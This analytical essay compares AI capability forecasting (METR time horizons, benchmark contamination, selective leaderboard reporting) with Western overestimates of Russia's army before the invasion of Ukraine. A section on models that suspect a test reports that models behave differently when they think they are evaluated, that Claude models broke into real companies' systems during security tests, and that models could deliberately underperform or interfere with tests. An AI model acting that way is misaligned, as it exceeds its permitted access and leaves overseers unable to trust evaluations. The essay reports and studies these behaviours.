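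Models trained with less compute than a fixed threshold can also become more capable as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, the requirement falls about 23-fold in three years, so performance that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2027.

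In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but defend it as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and regulators can check it fairly cheaply. This seems a reasonable way to use a measure of inputs. Russia's troop numbers were likewise a good reason to study its army closely, even though they were poor predictors of how the war would go.

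### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters can also extrapolate test results directly, without using compute. The best-known method comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take people.

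They assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take many hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. Each AI model then made about eight attempts at every task, with automatic scoring. To these results Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability *p* that a model completes a task of length *t*, which can be written as

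*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

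The hours measure how long tasks take people, and a model that succeeds is usually several times faster, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model with a two-hour horizon has an average success rate of about 50% on two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

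A model's time horizon also depends on whose work is timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed work on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the staff who maintained the code. The models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A horizon measured in contractor hours can therefore be many times longer than the same horizon measured in an experienced employee's hours.

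### From a time horizon to a date

To make a forecast, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. A working month is 167 hours, or 91 times o3's horizon, so reaching it would take about six and a half more doublings. At 207 days each, the horizon would reach a month around the end of 2028. Allowing for uncertainty in the trend, Kwa and colleagues put the date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

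Progress has since been faster. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, uses a new set of tasks, some much longer than the old ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Going from a working week (40 hours) to a working month (167 hours) takes about two more doublings. If the pace holds, a one-month horizon would arrive around mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in the original range.

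Any single horizon estimate is quite uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason was that the set had too few long tasks, and none that took more than 30 hours. METR therefore warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks extend the range, but most of their human times are estimates. When METR (2026) checked such estimates against timed work on the older tasks, it judged that one in five was wrong by more than a factor of four.

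The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve and on which tasks are included. In one check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only raise the model's success rate, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. In another check, METR left out the tasks whose solutions are public, and the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this removed a few long research problems on which the model had done very well.

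The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves but the growth rate stays the same. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

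Rapid growth also makes errors in the level matter less when forecasting dates. If all horizons are ten times too long, making up the difference takes 3.3 doublings, a delay of less than two years at the old pace and about one year at the new. In the Russian case, by contrast, an analyst who counted the national army instead of the invasion force could predict the wrong winner. The delay stays this short only if horizons are exaggerated by the same factor at every length. If they become more exaggerated as tasks get longer, true growth is slower than the trend line and the forecast dates could be much too early.

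Some evidence suggests that equal multiples of the time horizon can represent different gains in AI ability, which is a problem of construct validity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates from data, rather than assuming, how the difficulty of a task for AI rises with the time it takes a person. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. Their result does not make recent progress look smaller either, because models are now past the range where difficulty barely changed, and the reported doubling time has become shorter.

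### How the forecasts turned out

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, gives an unusually clear record of predictions. Around the end of 2024, it asked people what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, helped review the 421 responses. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The last column of the table shows the actual change divided by the change the median respondent expected, so a value above 1 means the forecast was too low.

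| | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
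| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.1 |

Respondents forecast the benchmark scores well. They were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because while the survey was open OpenAI announced o3, which had already scored 24%.

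Their forecasts of events outside the tests were worse. They expected the three companies' revenue to more than triple, but it grew more than sixfold from the figure in the survey. That figure was out of date. Revenue grew 4.8-fold from Epoch AI's better estimate of $6.4 billion, so even a respondent who started from that estimate and predicted a tripling would have been too low, at $19.2 billion. Their forecast of public concern was much too high.

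The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for autonomous action and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three rose, so the squared-error scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, about what answering 50% to each question would have scored. Three related questions are too few to measure anyone's skill, and the ratings are OpenAI's own judgments, but the contrast with the benchmark forecasts is clear. Epoch AI suggests that people had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from.

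Other forecasts of test results have mostly been too low. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, recalls that the creators of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, thought AI would need new kinds of breakthroughs to match people on it. Scores soon far exceeded even the highest predictions in a forecasting contest. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. By March Cotra thought this was much too conservative, and the working week reported in November is around the top of that range. The forecast and the November figure are based on different sets of tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.

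Some forecasts failed within months. *Think Fast*, an analysis with data up to April 2026, estimated how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. Its median prediction was that the 50% horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of that model, released in 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues were known for predicting fast progress, but in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) they called the extent to which AI was already speeding up AI research "very unexpected".

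Benchmarks can also reach their ceiling before forecasters have much of a trend to use. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch. Forecasters can tell little from a score near the bottom of the scale about when a leap will come, and they cannot tell how far a model has gone beyond the test once its score is near the top. High scores can also come from contamination, when test questions or answers end up in the training data.

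Forecasts of benchmark scores have therefore mostly been too low, whereas forecasters in February 2022 expected too much from the side with the larger numbers. But predicting next year's benchmark scores is like predicting how an army will do in next year's exercises, while the forecast about Kyiv was about a war. Someone can underestimate a model's future scores and still overestimate how useful it will be to an employer.

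Evidence about the models' usefulness in practice is mixed. The surge in revenue suggests that customers found them more valuable than forecasters had expected. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal OpenAI and Google data to argue that extrapolated time horizons are dozens of times too long for real research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of these top-scoring models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

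## Tests controlled by the party being judged

Before 2022, analysts could look at the Russian army's annual exercises as well as its troop numbers. Exercises are the closest thing to a test that an army at peace has, but the Russian army designed them, carried them out and announced the results itself. Similarly, AI developers often choose which benchmarks to run on a new model, run them and publish the scores.

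### The Zapad exercises

Each autumn Russia staged a large exercise, normally rotating it among its four main military districts. Zapad ("West") is the exercise held in the western district. Kofman (2021) explained in *Zapad 2021* that these exercises train troops but also advertise Russia's capabilities and its willingness to use them.

Russia's official attendance figures for its military exercises were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. It declared 12,700 participants in Zapad 2017 to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which oversees agreements on military openness, just below the 13,000 at which it would have had to invite foreign observers. *Understanding Russia's Great Games*, a post-mortem from the London defence think tank RUSI, cites Western experts' estimates that 65,000 to 70,000 Russian troops took part. Raam op Rusland, a Dutch website about Russia,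 puts the number at about 50,000.

A year later Russia's defence minister boasted that Vostok, the eastern exercise, would involve 300,000 troops, 1,000 aircraft and 80 warships. James Foggo, an American admiral then struggling to assemble 50,000 people for a NATO exercise, wondered how Russia had managed it and eventually realised that it had not. According to *Russia's army is in a woeful state*, published in The Economist in spring 2022, the organisers counted a company of at most 150 soldiers as a battalion or even a regiment, which has closer to 1,000. They also passed off single warships as squadrons.

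The official attendance figure for Zapad 2021 was 200,000. Kofman thought this was probably a gross exaggeration, and Raam op Rusland points out that it does not fit the amount of equipment. The part of the exercise in Belarus had 12,800 people and up to 350 pieces of equipment, or one piece for every 37 people. The whole exercise had up to 760 pieces, which would be one for every 263 people if the official figure were right. At the Belarusian ratio, 760 pieces would go with only about 28,000 people. Anyone could have made this check at the time, though it is not an estimate of attendance, because some kinds of unit need less equipment than others. RUSI still repeated the 200,000 figure after the invasion.

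Analysts could not have corrected such figures by reducing them all by the same proportion, because Russia gave a low number when a high one would have brought in observers, and high numbers when it wanted to impress. The Economist connects the exaggeration at Vostok with a 1995 argument by the political scientist James Fearon. He argued that leaders know more than outsiders about their own forces and may get a better deal in negotiations by misrepresenting them.

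In 2021 the troops also moved to their assigned training ranges two months early and rehearsed the events they would perform in September. Kofman called Zapad "by far the most scripted" of Russia's training events and wrote that it was not a stress test. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, also described it as increasingly scripted. Even so, Kofman concluded that the exercise confirmed Russia's military was a "combat credible force" with increased readiness and mobility, and CNAS considered it a useful snapshot of Russia's capacity to mobilise and supply large formations.

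This defence has some merit. A scripted exercise shows little about how well an army fights, but it does show whether the army can move troops and equipment to the right places on schedule. Within months, Russia did assemble a huge force around Ukraine.

Some observers drew broader conclusions from the exercises. Cohen and O'Brien cite the claim that Zapad 2021 was "not just military theater". That sentence comes from a summary printed above Kofman's article, and the summary leaves out the remark about a stress test. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service wrote that the exercise showed Russian capability and readiness still rising, and that its scale had grown steadily since 2009. According to Kofman, however, Zapad 2017 was smaller than the exercises of 2009 and 2013. Shortly before Zapad 2021 began, the Swedish analyst Johan Norberg complained in an article for the Foreign Policy Research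 Institute (2021) that few, if any, Western comments on the 2017 exercise had addressed what it meant for Russia's potential to fight wars.

Even an honestly run Zapad would not have tested the kind of operation Russia attempted in Ukraine. In the 2021 scenario, as RUSI describes it, three invented states, apparently standing for Lithuania, Latvia and Poland, invaded Belarus. Russian and Belarusian troops wore the invaders down on friendly soil and then counterattacked. In Ukraine the Russians were the invaders, and their enemy had time to prepare the ground. RUSI also says that Russia had practised nothing on this scale in its western district between 1981 and 2021, so its commanders had little experience of coordinating so many troops.

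### False reports and corruption

After the invasion, Norberg returned to the subject with two Swedish colleagues in *A Brutal Examination* (Dalsjö, Jonsson and Norberg 2022). They count themselves among the observers who had expected Russia to destroy Ukraine's armed forces. They found that Russian ground forces did not seem to fight as they had trained in the annual exercises. Analysts had expected brigades and divisions to attack with tanks, infantry and artillery together, but Russia sent battalion tactical groups into battle piecemeal.

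Part of their explanation is peacetime cheating. Officers who assume that no war will expose them can enrich themselves or neglect maintenance. To hide the gaps, subordinates send their superiors rosy reports and padded personnel lists. Small exaggerations compound as a report moves up the chain of command. If a unit has 65% of the soldiers it should have, and each of four levels of command raises the figure it receives by 10%, the general staff will read 0.65 × 1.1⁴, or about 95%.

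An article in *Militaire Spectator*, a Dutch military journal, observes that honest officers in such a system will almost by default submit the worst readiness reports in their unit, and that superiors then deny them promotion or colleagues force them out. Over time, this leaves more of the reporting to people willing to exaggerate readiness. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Roots of Russian Military Dysfunction* (2023) ranks the failure to pass on accurate information as one of the two most consequential weaknesses of the Russian state in the war.

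Dalsjö and colleagues suspect that Russia's leaders deceived themselves at least as much as they tried to deceive others. If Putin had known how bad the army's condition was, his expectation of success would be even harder to explain. Better spying would therefore have been of limited help, because an agent who copied the defence ministry's own readiness figures might have been misled too.

Western analysts paid little attention to this. Cohen and O'Brien collected 181 pre-war reports and articles and found that writing on Russia's military almost never used the word "corruption", which was far more common in discussions of Ukraine's. Writers who did mention Russian corruption usually treated it as a problem that reforms had largely solved. In 2020, an admiring article in The Economist reported that Russian prosecutors had charged 2,800 military officials the year before, over thefts of about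 $90 million, or roughly 0.15% of a $60 billion budget. That figure includes only prosecuted thefts, so an army that concealed most of its theft could have had a figure just as low. One of the few reports that treated corruption as a possible Russian weakness was also one of the few that strongly doubted Russia could succeed.

Renz stresses that corruption is hard to measure, which explains why nobody put a number on it, but not why analysts discussed it so much more for Ukraine than for Russia. Transparency International, a pressure group, ranked Ukraine 122nd and Russia 136th in its index of perceived corruption. The Economist infers from these similar ranks that corruption cannot be the whole reason for Russia's failure. Likewise, an analyst who had marked down both armies for corruption might have reached much the same estimate of their relative strength, whereas marking down only Ukraine's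 made the forecast worse.

### How a benchmark score can rise without the ability

High benchmark scores attract customers and investors, so AI developers also have a reason to make their models look strong. A score can overstate a model's ability even if nobody lies.

One cause is contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. If a model can solve a share *x* of the tasks by itself and remembers the answers to a random share *c* of them, its score is

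*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*

A model that can solve 60% of the tasks and remembers 20% of the answers scores 68%. A model that can solve 90% and also remembers 20% of the answers scores 92%. Remembering answers adds eight points to the weaker model's score and only two to the stronger one's, so contamination makes the models look closer in ability than they are.

Developers can also tune a model to a test without having seen the exact questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The researchers trained a model on different mixtures of data. When the share of data from the Arena increased from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a benchmark built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They attributed such gains to a better fit to the Arena rather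 than better general quality.

Selective reporting can raise a score without any training. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the Arena before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Even if all 27 were equally good, their scores would differ by chance, because each depends on a limited number of votes. If the errors are normally distributed, the best of the 27 scores would on average be about two standard errors too high. With a standard error of 10 points, a developer that publishes only the best result would gain about 20 points from luck.

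New votes after a release gradually remove the luck, but not the advantage of a version made to please voters. Meta's best-known entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, optimised for conversation, which reached second place. The downloadable version later entered the ranking at about 32nd. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Russia's military parades were similarly selective. A retired European general told The Economist that they had probably misled many Western officers by showing off the best equipment.

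### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the software-bug test on which AI Digest's respondents had been too optimistic, shows how hard a score can be to interpret. It contains 500 bugs from public Python projects. A model gets a bug's description and the unrepaired code, and its fix must pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI created this version in August 2024 after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed faulty ones. In February 2026 the company announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

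Many of the remaining problems were faulty too. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these. Some hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working solutions. Others checked for fixes to additional bugs.

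That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model without inside knowledge failed all of them, it could score at most 83.6%. The ceiling is rough because some of the faulty problems were extremely difficult rather than impossible. But the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, which is above that ceiling, so the respondents may have misjudged the test rather than the models.

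OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model noted that this parameter had been added in about version 4.1 of the software, a detail from the published release notes. GPT-5.2 may not have solved all 31 problems from memory, but they make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

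To see how widespread the contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording for some of the problems. This proves they had been exposed to those problems, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained as a result. Faulty tests lower scores and remembered answers raise them, so a score of 81% could be too low or too high.

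OpenAI was not a neutral judge, because a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.5, held the record of 80.9%. But it also published evidence against its own model and its own benchmark, with examples that others could check. Russia's defence ministry published nothing comparable about Zapad. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

### Models that suspect a test

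Developers also test how a model behaves, for instance whether it deceives users or breaks rules to finish a task. A model that recognises such a test may behave differently in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend.

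Anthropic's narrower measure uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for cases in which the model treats a situation as a test and this affects a substantive choice. Anthropic found such cases in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

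This objection matters because the share of suspected tests does not by itself show how misleading the results are. Let *s* be that share, *a* the rate of misbehaviour when the model suspects a test, and *b* the rate when it does not. The test will measure

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

Suppose that *s* is 96% and that the model misbehaves in 10% of the cases where it doesn't suspect a test. If it never misbehaves when it does suspect one, the measured rate is 0.4%, which is 25 times too low. If suspicion makes no difference, the measured rate is 10%, which is correct.

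Models can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The company's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

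Test awareness is not peculiar to AI, since Russian soldiers always knew that Zapad was an exercise. It affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability, because a model that recognises a benchmark still cannot solve problems beyond its ability, although it could deliberately underperform. Contamination and selective reporting are therefore more likely to distort forecasts of AI's abilities, while test awareness is more likely to distort judgments about its safety. AI agents have also sometimes interfered with the tests.

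### What outsiders can check

Foreign analysts could not set a test for a Russian brigade, but anyone with an account can test a released AI model many times, with small changes. Outsiders can therefore detect some of the problems above at modest cost. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new arithmetic problems to match the style and difficulty of a well-known public set. Some models' accuracy was as much as 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models did about as well on both sets.

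Test designers can also keep their questions secret, but it matters who has access. FrontierMath's problems were mostly unpublished when OpenAI announced o3's striking score on them in December 2024. Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI held back a separate set of problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own report of the score.

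Outsiders can do much less with unreleased models, because they need the company's permission. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the AI Security Institute for voluntary testing, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The company had not bypassed the institute before, and the institute did test a pre-release version of Anthropic's next model. Russia's declaration of 12,700 troops in 2017 also kept out observers, but Russia got around an international agreement, while Anthropic declined a voluntary test.

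Outside review can be useful even before the reviewers reach any conclusions. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during security tests, and disclosed three break-ins in July 2026. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found some that the search had missed, and they revealed a fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding any more cases of similar severity. The wider search was thorough, but Anthropic still ran it and used its own model to judge the results.

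METR's access has since grown. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had access much like that of its own employees, and compared the six to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

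These arrangements give outsiders far more access than Russia offered foreign analysts, including access to the kind of information that exercises and parades concealed. But outsiders still do not fully control the tests. The companies chose the assessors and negotiated the terms, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank without its consent.

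## Supply, manpower and command: why equipment did not become fighting power

Honest exercises and accurate readiness reports would have given analysts better figures for Russia's soldiers, tanks and aircraft, but they would still have had to work out how many of these could fight at the same time, far from their bases. A tank needs fuel, shells, a trained crew, infantry to protect it and sensible orders, and a serious shortage of any one of these can stop it from fighting.

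### From the depot to the front

*Feeding the Bear* (2021), published in War on the Rocks three months before the invasion, describes how supplies reach a Russian armoured column. Its author, Alex Vershinin, was an American lieutenant colonel who worked on military simulations. Trains carry shells and fuel from factories to army depots and then to a railhead, the last station the army can use. Soldiers there unload and sort the cargo, repack it for particular units, and store the rest where one hit will not blow up everything. Setting up a new railhead takes one to three days. Trucks carry the supplies onwards, and they also carry the fuel for the first three or four days, until pipeline troops have laid a line.

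Vershinin then estimated how far from its depots an army could fight, using what he called "simple beer math". A truck takes an hour to load and an hour to unload, averages 45 miles per hour and works 12 hours a day. The remaining hours go on maintenance, meals and sleep. A round trip to a unit *d* miles away therefore takes 2 + 2*d*/45 hours.

On paper, each Russian field army has a support brigade with 150 general cargo trucks, as well as specialised ones. The army also has 56 to 90 rocket launchers, and reloading each one takes a full truckload. The last two columns of the table apply the trip times to the 150 cargo trucks.

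| Distance from depot | Round trip | Trips a day | Truckloads a day | Share needed to replace one rocket volley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 miles | 4 hours | 3 | 450 | 12–20% |
| 90 miles | 6 hours | 2 | 300 | 19–30% |
| 180 miles | 10 hours | 1 | 150 | 37–60% |

Vershinin concluded that the Russian army did not have enough trucks to supply itself more than 90 miles from its supply dumps. To fight at 180 miles, it would need twice as many. The limit is less sharp than it looks, because it comes partly from counting only whole trips. At 100 miles, a truck could still average 1.9 trips a day. Speed matters more than this rounding, since trucks averaging 22.5 miles per hour can make two trips a day only to units within 45 miles.

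This forecast also relied on counts. Vershinin took the number of support brigades from *The Military Balance*, the yearbook other analysts used to look up tanks and aircraft. It listed ten for twelve armies and four smaller corps. But he was counting support units, whose shortage would limit an attack, rather than tanks, which Russia had in abundance.

Most of the article was about an imagined attack on the Baltic states or Poland. Vershinin thought Russia had ample combat power to take the Baltic capitals but could not supply the attack without a pause. His brief advice on Ukraine was to watch the build-up of supplies and support troops instead of counting the combat units at the border. This approach had worked in spring 2021, when Russian troops gathered near Ukraine. Western governments dismissed the threat partly because the necessary support units were missing, and no invasion followed.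 Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, think the Kremlin learned from this that it could bring up such units faster than the West could react.

### The road to Kyiv

The advance on Kyiv covered roughly 90 miles, according to *Russian Military Logistics in the Ukraine War* (Schwartz, Fink and colleagues, 2023). Trucks might have just managed to supply it on clear roads, but a week into the invasion a column up to 40 miles long was stuck almost 20 miles from the city's outskirts. The combat units could fight for only about three days without resupply, and hungry soldiers were reportedly looting shops.

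East of the capital, Ukrainian troops held Chernihiv, Nizhyn and Sumy. Because the Russians had bypassed such cities, they had not captured the rail connections and depended on trucks. Schwartz and colleagues quote a report that these Russian troops could not advance more than 90 to 100 kilometres (56 to 62 miles) from their supply warehouses. By Vershinin's arithmetic, trucks can make two trips a day over that distance if they average about 30 miles per hour, a plausible speed on crowded roads under attack. Two tank regiments in the north-east abandoned more than 40 tanks because fuel trucks could not keep up. O'Brien noted that only one Russian thrust, from Sumy towards Kyiv, had gone well past 140 kilometres, which is close to Vershinin's limit (The Bulwark's *Russia's Logistical Nightmare Will Keep Getting Worse*).

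Poor command made the shortages worse. Most units received their orders only 24 hours before the invasion and set off without enough fuel, ammunition, food or maps. Without time to coordinate, many took the same roads, got mixed up and blocked the junctions. Their headquarters then lost track of them. In March, only 10–20% of the radio traffic between brigades and their battalions was about managing combat, and most of the rest was about where units were. The whole operation had no single commander until April, according to Saradzhyan (2022) in *What Went Wrong With Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?*, a collection of expert explanations.

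Even so, the Russians north of Kyiv outnumbered the Ukrainians by 12 to one, according to Zabrodskyi and colleagues. They rely on unpublished data from Ukraine's General Staff and call their account testimony rather than academic study. Two of them took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions. If the figure is right, Strachan was wrong that Russia had no local superiority on this route, and Russia had four times the advantage an attacker needs under the three-to-one rule. By Lanchester's square law, each Ukrainian soldier would have had to be as effective as 144 Russians to match them. But the law assumes that all the troops can fire at the enemy, and troops queuing on a forest road cannot. Zabrodskyi and colleagues write that the Russians had pushed too many troops into too narrow an area, where Ukrainian artillery shelled them throughout March.

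Russian troops in the south did better over a longer distance. The advance from Crimea to Kherson covered roughly 120 miles, but it could draw on two rail lines. Ukraine's defences were also weaker there, so the railways explain only part of the difference. The later fighting in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, shows their effect more clearly. The Russians could unload most trains 30 to 50 kilometres from the front, and their artillery fired about 20,000 shells a day. Vershinin had estimated 50 truckloads for 4,000 shells, so 20,000 would take 250 truckloads. A truck can make three trips a day at that range, so 84 trucks could deliver the shells, compared with 250 trucks from a depot 180 miles away.

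Russia had also brought few support troops for so many combat units. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with just under 200,000 troops, including about 50 battalion-sized combat units. Russia attacked Ukraine with a force of similar size but more than 100 such units. An analyst who compared only the number of battalions would have rated the Russian force twice as strong as the American one, although Russia had twice as many battalions only because it had fewer troops to supply them.

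Researchers disagree about how much of the failure was due to supply. Ti (2022), in *Russian Military Logistics*, considers inadequate logistics a major factor. Schwartz and colleagues put much of the blame on the invasion plan, which sent troops along six or more routes at once. The two explanations are compatible, because whether a supply system is adequate depends on the plan it has to support.

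On 10 March 2022, Vershinin (2022) wrote in *Russia’s Logistical Problems May Slow Down Russia’s Advance* that supply shortages were "unlikely to stop" the advance. Within a month the Russians had left the Kyiv region, partly because they could not bring up enough artillery and ammunition, though they advanced again in the Donbas that spring. Vershinin had identified a real limit and estimated it fairly well, but this was not enough to predict the result of a battle.

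### Battalion tactical groups

The combat units that analysts counted before the invasion were mostly battalion tactical groups. Each was a battalion of infantry or tanks from a brigade or regiment, with artillery, air defence, engineers and other support attached. From 2016 every brigade or regiment was supposed to be able to send two. They were to be made up entirely of officers and professional soldiers on contract, because there were political restrictions on using conscripts abroad.

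The army came to measure its readiness by its number of battalion tactical groups. According to official figures collected in *Not Built for Purpose* (Kofman and Lee, 2022), Russia had 66 groups in 2016 and 168 in August 2021, an increase of more than 150%. Over roughly the same period, the number of contract soldiers in all the armed forces grew by about 5%, from 384,000 to 405,000.

The army apparently got its extra groups by making them smaller. Officials said a group had 700 to 900 people, but captured documents and leaked staff lists showed many had 400 to 600. The official strength of an infantry battalion fell from 461 or 539 soldiers to about 345, and many battalions went to war with 230 to 280.

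The shortage of infantry was worse than these totals suggest. Under the new rules, a full squad had seven soldiers and one armoured vehicle. Three soldiers operated the vehicle, which left four to fight on foot. Many squads had only five soldiers, which left two, so a 29% cut in the squad's size halved its infantry. Some vehicles carried only their crews. Armoured vehicles need soldiers on foot around them to deal with anti-tank teams, and Kofman and Lee think the lack of infantry helps explain why so many Russian columns were ambushed. They also suggest that units abandoned so many vehicles partly because they had too few people for them.

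The shortage of contract soldiers also affected supply. The army had relied on conscripts to drive its trucks, so it was short of drivers once the invasion began. Counting trucks would not have revealed this, just as counting tanks did not reveal the shortage of trucks.

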